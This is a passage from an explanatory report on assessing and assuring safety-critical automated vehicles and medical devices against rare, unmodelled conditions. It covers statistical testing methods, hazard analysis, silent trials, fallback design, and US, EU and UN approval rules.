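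The initial belief is difficult to choose. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) let an assessor state only what the evidence can support. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then assumes the least favourable initial belief consistent with those statements.

An assessor might start out 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate given in RAND's report. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car's rate is exactly a hundredth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate, so the odds in favour of the lower rate are 9 to 1. The car would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death at the lower rate, and a 47% chance at the higher rate. If it drives that far without a death, the odds become 9 × 0.99/0.47, or 19 to 1, and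 the assessor can be 95% confident that the car has the lower rate. That distance is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles.

But that confidence was already 90% before the car was driven, and the 69 million miles raised it only to 95%. A death would also greatly increase the number of miles required. With a lower limit of one death in 10^15 miles, an example Zhao and colleagues give, a single death would raise the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million by the ordinary method. This is because the initial belief included the possibility that a safe car was almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is dangerous.

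The 90% figure therefore needs a good justification. Tests of the car's emergency systems could provide part of it, but those tests are unlikely to include conditions the engineers have not thought of.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends this work to systems moved to new surroundings. In its invented example, a car that has driven safely in a city in winter will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios completed safely provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios safely, the winter evidence raises confidence that it meets the safety target from about 84% to 90%. More winter driving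 would add little.

This is a sensible compromise between counting all the old evidence and discarding it. But the comparison of 9% with 14% includes only difficulties that somebody listed. It would not help with moving a car from Sweden to Australia if nobody had listed hopping animals as a difficulty.

### Measuring more frequent events

Another way to shorten a test is to measure something that happens more often than the harm itself. For example, suppose one in 50 needless activations of automatic emergency braking causes a rear-end collision. Then the acceptable rate of needless activations is 50 times the acceptable rate of such collisions, and the test can be one-fiftieth as long.

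If near misses occur once every 10,000 miles, a fleet will record about 96 of them in 960,000 miles, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%. To get a crash rate, engineers must multiply that rate by the share of near misses that become crashes. They need crash data to estimate this share, and the share may change with the software or the surroundings. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting such figures from an older system to a new one.

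A near-miss count can also leave out the most serious failures. If a car's software mistakes an animal for litter, the car may pass within centimetres of the animal without recording anything unusual.

Even detailed records can be hard to interpret. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts still have to work out whether the car would have crashed without the intervention. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that count such a monitor's errors without separating needless interventions from missed hazards. It finds that these records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

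Developers can also test redundant sensors separately. If two sensors each miss one object in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one object in 100 million. A rate that low is hard to test directly, but testing each sensor is feasible. However, if 1% of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, both will miss about one object in a million, 100 times as many.

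### Simulation and accelerated testing

In random testing, nothing dangerous happens most of the time. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates this with one car following another. Accelerated testing concentrates on the dangerous situations, and importance sampling then corrects for testing them more often than they occur.

Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply once in 10,000 real scenarios, and the automated car crashes in one of every 200 such cases. Random testing would produce one of these crashes per 2 million scenarios on average, while simulating 2,000 sharp cut-ins would produce about ten. Engineers can multiply the simulated crash rate, 0.5%, by the real frequency of cut-ins, 1 in 10,000, to get the overall rate of one in 2 million. This method needs far fewer scenarios than random testing, but engineers must know how often cut-ins happen on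 the road, and the simulator must represent them correctly.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error in a simulated failure rate. Running more simulations reduces random error but not bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road. To reduce bias, engineers have to improve the simulator. For example, if the simulated kangaroos never hop, no number of runs will reveal the distance error that hopping causes.

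One proposed check compares the simulator with a sample of real driving. In an invented example, near misses occur in 17 of 500 real scenarios (3.4%) but only 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%), so the simulator fails the check. This can work for near misses, but not for much rarer failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, there is a 95% chance that 500 real scenarios will contain none. In that case, a simulator that never produces the failure will appear to match real driving.

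*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) describes a model of driving behaviour that fits data from several continents and produces crash rates consistent with real statistics. The model makes simulated traffic more realistic, but it does not test how a camera responds to glare or an unfamiliar animal.

Other researchers use simulation to find failures rather than to estimate how often they happen. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches for rare failures in commercial planning software, which fails far less often than standard driver models. It reduces the failures to a few underlying patterns, which caused collisions again in the same and similar scenarios. The paper identifies two remaining problems, overfitting to a narrow set of scenarios and mode collapse, in which a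 search keeps finding the same kinds of failure. The car may therefore still have faults when a search stops finding new failures.

### Covering the scenarios

Developers can also divide driving into categories of scenario and test each one. This makes gaps visible and keeps common situations from taking up the whole test. But testing every category does not show how much risk remains, as Zhao and colleagues emphasise in the 2025 paper. To calculate that risk, developers must multiply the failure rate in each category by its share of real driving and add up the results.

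Spreading tests evenly across categories of driving does not always find more faults than sampling ordinary driving at random. Suppose a fault causes a failure in one of every 100,000 real scenarios, and a developer can run 10,000 tests. If the tests are a random sample of real driving, the chance of finding the fault is 9.5%. If the developer instead divides driving into 100 categories and runs 100 random tests in each, the chance falls to about 1% when the fault occurs only in a category that makes up 10% of real driving.

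| Where the fault lies | Failure rate in that category | Chance that 100 tests there find it |
|---|---|---|
| A category that makes up 0.1% of driving | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| A category that makes up 10% of driving | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Testing by category is much better in the first case and much worse in the second, even though the fault causes the same number of failures on the road in both. It works best when the failures are concentrated in a rare category that the developer thought to include.

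The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1980 study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing dozens of these may improve safety less than fixing one common fault. These bugs still matter in a large fleet, because 5,000 vehicles running continuously would together encounter each one about once a year.

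## Methods for finding and containing unmodelled conditions

Testing can miss a rare condition, so engineers also look for such conditions through analysis and check each new site before they rely on a system there. They will still miss some conditions, so the design needs to limit the harm when one occurs.

### The ISO 21448 procedure

ISO 21448 arranges the search as a loop, which Betschinske and colleagues summarise clause by clause. Engineers first specify the system and what it depends on. They then list the hazardous things the vehicle could do, such as braking for no reason, and set aside only those that people can generally control or that harm nobody. This step also covers situations outside the operational design domain, since a car may enter them by mistake. For each remaining hazard, the engineers set an acceptance criterion, the highest risk they will accept. In the standard's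 example, an automatic emergency brake may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

Next, the engineers look for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that would expose them. If the risk seems too high, they can use one or more of the remedies ISO lists, such as modifying the system, restricting its use or handing control to a person. Any such change brings new assumptions, so the engineers return to the specification. Once no further change seems necessary, they test the known scenarios, explore unknown ones and judge whether the remaining risk meets the criterion. After release, they monitor the vehicles to check that judgement. Nolte and colleagues argue that, in severe cases, a company with a good safety culture must be able to ground its fleet until it has dealt with the problem.

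The loop's main advantage is that it ties tests and restrictions to written assumptions, so engineers know which tests to repeat when an assumption changes. It helps less with writing the initial list of assumptions.

Teams may also miss conditions that combine problems covered by different standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of how outward-facing sensors fail, gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. The crack is a hardware fault under ISO 26262, and the moisture is an environmental condition under ISO 21448. If one team analyses faults in dry weather and another analyses damp weather with an intact lens, both could miss the combination.

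### A fall-detection camera on a night ward

ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles, but a hospital could follow the same steps, as in this invented example. A ceiling camera on a day ward raises an alarm when a standing patient drops to the floor within two seconds. The hospital wants to use it on a night ward, where a nurse currently looks in on each patient every hour. The engineers begin with the assumptions that held during the day.

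| Assumption on the day ward | What changes at night | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The room is lit | The camera switches to infrared | A patient in a pale gown blends into the floor |
| Patients fall from standing | Some slide slowly out of bed | The movement is too slow to count as a fall |
| The body is visible | Bedding comes down with the patient | The software detects only a heap of blankets |
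| A nurse is close by | Two nurses look after 30 patients | The alarm works but help comes late |

The last row has nothing to do with the camera, and a team that tested only the software would probably leave it out.

The hazard is a patient lying undiscovered on the floor. With hourly checks, a patient who falls waits 30 minutes on average, so the engineers require an average wait well below that. Volunteers stage 40 falls from standing and 20 slow slides in a dark room. The camera detects 38 of the falls but only six of the slides. If half of real night-time falls are slides, it would detect about 63% of all night-time falls.

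The engineers add a second rule, which raises an alarm when anyone has been on the floor for 20 seconds, however they got there. The camera now detects 17 of the 20 slides. If half of all falls are slides, it detects about 90% of falls overall. But the new rule also raises an alarm when a nurse kneels to empty a drainage bag. Kneeling is a new triggering condition for a new hazard, calling a nurse away unnecessarily, so the engineers repeat the process. The hospital could also restrict the camera's use, for example by giving patients who tend to slide out of bed a pressure mat instead.

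If a nurse reaches detected patients in four minutes on average, and hourly checks find the other 10% after an average of 30 minutes, the average wait is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30, or 6.6 minutes. This comfortably meets the criterion, but 17 detections in 20 slides is a small sample, and the true detection rate for slides could plausibly be between 62% and 97%. The staged falls also cover only the conditions the engineers listed in the table. If relatives sometimes sleep on a mattress beside the bed, the camera will raise an alarm all night, and nobody will find out until it runs on a real ward.

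### Structured hazard analysis

Engineers can find more hazards by working through a system methodically. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists what could go wrong at each step and scores it for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts instead from the commands that people and software give each other. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed STPA because many accidents arise from unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. Most failures in this report also arose this way.

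An STPA team takes each command and asks what happens if someone fails to give it, gives it incorrectly, gives it at the wrong time, or lets it last too long or stop too soon. The team can apply these questions to a remote assistant who tells a driverless taxi whether a school bus has its signals on. If no answer comes, the taxi blocks the road, as many did in the San Francisco power cut. If the answer is wrong, the taxi may pass the bus, as one did in Austin. A late answer may describe signals that have since changed. Relying on an answer for too long is dangerous if the bus driver then switches the signals on. A team can ask these questions before any such event, although the answers are easier to list afterwards.

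*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of the method at Massachusetts General Hospital on a radiotherapy machine that adapts the treatment plan to a new scan at each session. The researchers met monthly for a year, examined 119 commands and found 496 ways a command could be unsafe. Existing checks would detect about half of these. Most involved interactions between staff and the system, and the most common causes were forgetfulness and rushing. The hospital added training, team briefings and reviews, but treatments began during the study and the procedures kept changing, so the researchers could not measure whether errors fell.

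A hospital in Würzburg, Germany, provided a better test of such predictions. Before using the same type of machine, staff listed 122 failure modes by FMEA. In *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) compared this list with the 126 irregularities that staff recorded in the first year, most of which they caught in routine checks. Many of the predicted problems had occurred or nearly occurred, but other problems came as a surprise. In one case, the area to be treated only just fitted the machine's field when staff made the plan. By the day of treatment, the patient's anatomy or position had changed so that the area no longer fitted, and the machine could not extend the field. Some of the safeguards introduced after the first analysis had also created new risks. The review took the team about 100 hours, and preparing for it took roughly as long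 again.

It is unclear which method is better. The *STPA Handbook*, written by the method's developers, reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) reports similar results from applying both to one collision avoidance system. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily better. Checking the predictions against a year of records, as the Würzburg team did, seems a more useful test than counting them, and a hospital can do it with whichever method it already knows.

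### Generated scenarios and fleet logs

Software can produce test scenarios much faster than people can write them. Shinde and colleagues combine the conditions in an operational design domain with 21 driving behaviours. One combination might be changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. With four kinds of weather, three light levels and three speeds, the 21 behaviours would give 756 combinations. This is a good way to find missed combinations of listed conditions. One of the behaviours is responding to emergency vehicles, but a patrol car weaving across the freeway to hold back traffic will be tested only if somebody adds it as a variant.

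Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used AI agents running on a laptop to search for edge cases. A language model designed a layout of obstacles and numbered tiles, and a second model criticised it. A simulated robot with lidar then tried to visit the tiles in order. If the robot failed, the first model produced similar layouts. Otherwise, the model tried something new. The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators, running every layout 50 times.

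The robot failed and collided more often in the agents' layouts. The worst layouts had dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point, which engineers can use directly as a triggering condition. But the agents covered less of the space than random generation did, because they usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles and tended to arrange the obstacles along eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods.

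The agents found difficult arrangements of things the researchers had already put in the simulation. Every obstacle stood still, so the agents could not have discovered that the robot mishandles a person walking past. A language model's training data includes text about kangaroos and floods, so with a richer simulator it could suggest kinds of condition that a particular team had overlooked. But the test would reveal nothing unless the simulator reproduced the condition's effect on the sensors.

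Fleet recordings contain things nobody imagined, but engineers have to find them among millions of ordinary miles. Many searches start from a known failure. Hodge and colleagues describe a system that looks for patterns in a vehicle's failures and then retrieves similar scenarios from a database, which mostly yields variants of those failures. Engineers can search more broadly by looking for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a safety driver taking over or conflicting readings from two sensors, whatever the cause.

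A search of fleet logs for moments when the camera and another sensor gave very different distances could have revealed Volvo's kangaroo problem, even if nobody had thought about hopping. The logs would have had to include roads with kangaroos, because they can reveal new kinds of condition only where the fleet has already driven. A log search will also miss any object that every sensor missed.

### Checks at the place of use

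A local check can reveal conditions that are ordinary at one site but absent from the developer's data. For example, a hospital can cheaply test whether tag readers disturb its pumps by running a spare pump into a beaker, setting a reader to full power, and bringing the reader closer until the pump stops or raises an alarm. Testing 30 pump models with four readers, at ten minutes per pair, would take 20 hours. In the laboratory experiments, the distance at which interference began differed so much between devices that a general rule about distance is a poor substitute for this test. The hospital has to repeat the test when it buys a new reader, and the test will not reveal problems caused by a television transmitter or a helium leak.

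Hospitals can test predictive software in a silent trial, in which the model processes patients' data in real time but the staff treating those patients don't see the results. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists other uses of such trials, including choosing alarm thresholds and checking that the system works with the hospital's other software.

*The silent trial* describes how such a trial prevented a serious mistake with a model built to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the proportions of left and right kidneys affected, and the image format all differed from the original data. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets, which gives some assurance that the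 corrections worked. Nobody had received the wrong treatment because of the model.

A silent trial can also show that a threshold needs to change. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that in a silent run in mid-2020, 10.1% of the chest X-ray examinations came from patients who deteriorated within four days, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. As with the sepsis alerts, a smaller share of warnings is correct when the condition is rarer. If a model detected 80% of such cases and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, about half its warnings would be correct at the earlier rate, but only 31% at the later one.

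Silent trials are still small if the aim is to find rare conditions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial, covering 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicts length of stay at a children's heart service in London. The invented night ward, with 30 beds, might have only four falls in a month. A month-long silent trial there would provide plenty of data on false alarms, including those from relatives on mattresses, but too few falls to show much about missed ones.

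A silent trial also cannot show how staff will respond, because they don't see the system's output. A sensible next step is to let a few staff use the system while the old checks continue. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, with widely varying methods and no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Lana Tikhomirov, calling the lack of guidance "concerning".

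The closest equivalent on the road is supervised driving in a new city, with a safety driver ready to take over. The team will soon meet the city's common conditions but can easily miss rare ones, and what it meets depends on the time of year as well as the distance driven. A company that tested in Austin only in July would meet few school buses, and one that tested in a northern city only in summer would meet no snow. Safety drivers also tend to step in before anything goes wrong, so engineers have to work out from the recording what the car would have done otherwise.

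### Sensors with different weaknesses

When a search has missed a condition, a second type of sensor may still prevent harm. The benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each of which misses 2% of obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | Empty scenes with braking |
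|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 2% | 1% |
| Any of the three detects an obstacle | 0.0008% | 3% |
| At least two agree | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| All three agree | 5.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two sensors to agree seems to be the best compromise because it does better in both columns than using one sensor, but it can fail in dense fog, which can blind the camera and the lidar together. The radar may still detect a stopped truck, but the other two sensors will outvote it. The rule works in fog only if the software detects that those two sensors are blinded and ignores their readings.

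Adding a second sensor of the same type protects against a broken part but not against a weakness that both sensors share. If a child on paracetamol wears two glucose sensors of a type that reacts to the drug, both will read too high and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. A second pulse oximeter of the same model on a patient's other hand would have the same bias on dark skin. Sensors of different types cost more and need more maintenance, and their disagreements take work to resolve, but they are one of the few protections against a condition that nobody has identified.

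### Limits on where and when a system runs

Restricting a system is often the quickest remedy. A company can keep its cars off certain roads within hours, as Waymo did after its flood incident, while a new version of the software may take months. The difficulty is choosing a restriction that matches the weakness.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that a single limit on camera noise is too strict, because four of the six manoeuvres in their experiment tolerated more noise. They propose a separate noise limit for each manoeuvre and a limit on how often severe errors may occur. The limit on severe errors seems valuable, given the severe mistakes at stop signals. The separate noise limits may help less than Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest, because lane keeping and following another vehicle still need the stricter limit, and almost every trip requires them.

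Hospitals can restrict a model to the patients for whom it works well. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, discusses a breast cancer model trained only on data from women. The ethicists Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu would let doctors use a model like this for women and withhold it from men, so that women don't have to wait for researchers to collect data on a much rarer disease in men. This is reasonable as long as the excluded patients still get good care without the model. But sex, age and ethnicity are only rough guides to where a model fails, because a woman scanned on an unusual machine may be less like the training data than some of the men.

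### Detecting poor sensing and unfamiliar inputs

A more precise restriction would apply only when something is wrong with the current input. Degradation detection is one way to do this, but only if it looks for the right sign. Tesla's version missed glare and fog in several crashes, and a check for noisy readings would have missed the gyroscope's drift in helium. Lee's fog method is more promising because it gives the car a range it can use to set a safe speed.

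Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the data used to develop the model. One method treats low confidence as a warning, but a model can also be very confident on inputs unlike any in its training data. Another measures how far the input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Both methods require engineers to choose a threshold, which is very difficult when the events to be detected are rare.

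Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 frames, it will flag an average of 0.95 unfamiliar frames and about 500 ordinary ones, or more than 500 false alarms for each true one. At ten frames a second, a false alarm would come about every two seconds. For false alarms not to outnumber true ones, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary frame in 10,500.

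Requiring five flagged frames in a row would remove nearly all the false alarms if the frames were independent, but an odd shadow that fools the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. If a tenth of the falsely flagged frames belonged to runs of five or more, about 50 of those frames would remain.

The system's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy. A car cannot brake every two seconds, but it could save the flagged frames for engineers to examine later. At ten seconds a frame, a reviewer would need about an hour and a half to find one that was truly unfamiliar, which a development team might consider worthwhile.

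The numbers are better when unfamiliar inputs are more common. Paragon proposes comparing each patient's image with a device's training and testing data before the doctor uses the device. The comparison would combine several measures, such as how many training images closely resemble the patient's and how similar the nearest test image is. Resemblance to the testing data would count for more, because the developer checked the device's accuracy on those images. The manufacturer could keep the data secret. If an image proved unusual, the doctor could avoid the device, seek another check or trust the result less.

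If one patient in 50 had an unusual image, a detector with the same error rates would flag 68 of every 1,000 patients, 19 of them correctly. A doctor could plausibly take a second look at all 68. The proposal would probably have caught the change of image format in the kidney study. But Paragon accepts that researchers still have to find suitable thresholds by experiment, and that an unusual image does not mean the device will fail.

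Errors that leave the input looking normal are more worrying, because comparing inputs with past data can't reveal them. An oximeter reading of 94% or a glucose reading of 171 mg/dL looks ordinary whether or not it is correct. A picture of a kangaroo in mid-hop may closely resemble the training pictures even though the software misjudges the animal's distance.

### Stopping, handing over and calling for help

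A system that detects a problem needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually good enough for a taxi on a quiet street, but on a freeway a stopped car is a hazard. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 m to stop. If the car stopped because fog had cut visibility to 50 m, that driver will see it too late to stop.

Slowing down and leaving the lane is generally safer, but it takes time and working sensors. A car that needs 30 seconds at 15 m/s to reach a shoulder or an exit travels another 450 m, and roadworks may have closed the shoulder. The design therefore has to keep enough sensing in reserve for that distance, and the car has to start its fallback while it can still sense its surroundings. Handing over to a person also requires time in reserve, and the driver in the Xiaomi crash had only a few seconds.

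Hospitals have no equivalent of a vehicle pulling over, because the patient's illness continues when the machine stops. If an insulin pump stops delivery because its glucose sensor may be wrong, the patient's glucose may rise, but if it continues, it may deliver too much insulin. A monitor that switches itself off leaves the patient unobserved. The fallback is usually a member of staff, who has to know that the machine has stopped and be free to come.

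Too many alarms undermine this arrangement. Suppose the night-ward camera raises one false alarm per bed each night. That makes 900 false alarms a month, compared with three or four alarms for real falls. At two minutes each, the false alarms take an hour of nursing time every night, and staff will soon learn that an alarm almost never means a fall. A still picture sent with the alarm might let a nurse dismiss most of them in seconds. If not, the hospital may do better to accept a few more missed falls in order to reduce false alarms enough for nurses to trust the rest.

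Remote assistance has a similar weakness, as Waymo found in the San Francisco power cut. If 1,000 taxis each ask one question every five hours and an answer takes a minute, three or four people will be busy at any time. If a storm makes each taxi ask every ten minutes, the company needs 100 people. It can't keep that many waiting for a storm, so it needs a fallback that works when nobody answers, and a rule for taking cars off the road before the queue grows. The scope of ISO 21448 includes remote assistance, so engineers should look for its triggering conditions as they do for a camera.

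A fallback can also get weaker as people come to trust the main system. When the radiotherapy machine in Würzburg failed to produce an adapted plan, staff could return to the original one, but Wegener and colleagues warn that this may compromise treatment if doctors have reduced the safety margins around the target because they expected daily adaptation. The night ward could make the same mistake if it reduced patient checks from every hour to every four hours once the camera was in place. The one patient in ten whose fall the camera missed would then wait two hours on average, as would anyone who fell while it was out of order. Keeping the hourly checks would lose much of the saving in nurses' time, but a patient whose fall the camera missed would wait no longer than before.

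## Approval and monitoring in road transport and health care

Companies and hospitals can adopt any of these safeguards, but the law requires only some. The main official check also comes at a different stage in each sector. In the United States, a new patient monitor or insulin pump generally needs the FDA's permission before sale, while no federal agency tests how a driverless car drives before it carries passengers. The table shows the US rules as of late 2026.

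| Question | Driverless cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company show before release? | No federal test of driving; some states require a permit | Usually that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale |
| Who checks local conditions? | The company, sometimes with a state regulator | Mostly the hospital |
| What must they report afterwards? | Certain crashes; California adds system failures and stranded vehicles | Deaths, serious injuries and, for manufacturers, some malfunctions |
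| Who reviews updates? | Usually the company alone | FDA, if the change is significant and outside an agreed plan |
| Who can stop the system? | The company, NHTSA or the state | The hospital, the manufacturer or FDA |

### What companies must show before release

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), these standards are designed mainly around vehicles with human drivers. They cover parts such as brakes and mirrors, but not whether software stops at a flooded road. In the federal rulemaking agenda published by the White House budget office (OMB), NHTSA acknowledges that there is no uniform way to assess the safety of automated driving systems.

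NHTSA wants to fill this gap with objective tests of driving behaviour, and scheduled a first request for comments for October 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. However, a published test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and developers can tune their software to it. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on roadworks and remote assistance. Comments on the guidance are open until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

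Until then, the states decide. In California, a company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles before it can deploy driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the stricter rules that the department adopted in April 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one, driving at least 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the company must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

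Approval has to rest mainly on the safety case, because 50,000 miles is too short a distance to measure a car's injury rate reliably. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.04 injuries on average over that distance. A car with ten times that injury rate would still have a 68% chance of finishing the phase without causing an injury.

Safety cases are also central to the new international rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The regulations consist of two texts with similar content but different legal effects.

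Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each country decides whether to put it into national law (NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

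Under these rules, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, submit a safety case and monitor its vehicles after release. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), but the rules set no numerical thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests.

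This approach suits unmodelled conditions better than a fixed test does, because an official can ask about any condition they think of, including one that appeared last month in another country. But it is less consistent. For example, no authority can directly verify the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and two authorities could reasonably disagree about how much evidence is enough. In a paper for the October 2026 meeting of the UN working group, Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provision for assessing some of its requirements.

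The European Union has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended in March 2026. Authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver and provides for authorisation before use. But the Act still needs secondary legislation, guidance and approval procedures, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. The government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

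Two voluntary standards help companies prepare the evidence. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address but sets no minimum level of performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI models inside road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a complement to the standards on faults and on SOTIF. They say it is for use whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model whose behaviour could contribute to the risk.

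Medical devices face an earlier official check than automated vehicles do, but the check is often narrow. Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Clearance often does not require a prospective study, which would follow patients while staff use the device. A new device can also have the same weaknesses as the older one. For example, a pulse oximeter that performs as well as its predecessor may have the same bias on dark skin. The FDA reserves its most demanding review, premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices.

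In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers provide evidence of how their devices perform in relevant groups of patients and consider how performance may change after release. The guidance would not be binding even in final form.

EU medical device law requires a clinical evaluation for every device, and an independent organisation called a notified body reviews all but the lowest-risk products. The EU's AI Act will add requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI devices that need this review. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these requirements would start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

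### When the building, network or patients change

A robotaxi company designs the software, runs the cars and sees the data, so it is clearly the one that should respond when a city changes its roadworks signs. In a hospital, different organisations do these jobs. The manufacturer, which knows how the device works, may never hear about a new wall on the ward, and the hospital does not know which signals the device needs.

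Two standards divide the work. ISO 14971 covers the manufacturer's risk management. The manufacturer identifies hazards in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduces the risks, judges what remains and keeps collecting information after release. IEC 80001-1 covers the organisation that connects devices to a network, usually the hospital, which should manage the risks before, during and after the connection. Regulators widely accept ISO 14971 as a way of meeting legal requirements, but hospitals generally have no legal duty to follow IEC 80001-1. In practice the division looks roughly like this:

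| Change | What the manufacturer should supply | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Building: a wall, a tag reader, a scanner | The radio fields the device tolerates and the distances to keep | Tell its device engineers before the work starts, and test afterwards |
| Network: a new router or records system | The connection the device needs and what it does without one | Send test alarms all the way to a nurse after each change |
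| Patients: a ward starts admitting children | Which patients were in the tests and which are outside the intended use | Compare the new patients with both lists and measure performance |

A hospital that operates a device outside its intended use takes on much of the responsibility for the result. But the instructions don't relieve the manufacturer of all responsibility. If many hospitals bring tag readers close to a pump, the manufacturer can foresee this and should design for it, or at least warn about it clearly.

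Changes that nobody connects with the device are harder to deal with. Builders who install a wall do not think of it as a change to an alarm system, and the patients may change too gradually for anyone to notice. The AI Act would help a little. Organisations that use high-risk AI must ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. This gives hospitals a clearer duty than a voluntary standard does, although a small hospital may not have anyone qualified to carry it out.

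Driver assistance is closer to the hospital pattern than robotaxis are, because Tesla designs the system but each owner decides whether to use it in fog.

### Reports, updates and the power to stop

Medical device manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but the federal crash-reporting order for vehicles does not cover near misses. NHTSA has asked to renew the order with lighter requirements.

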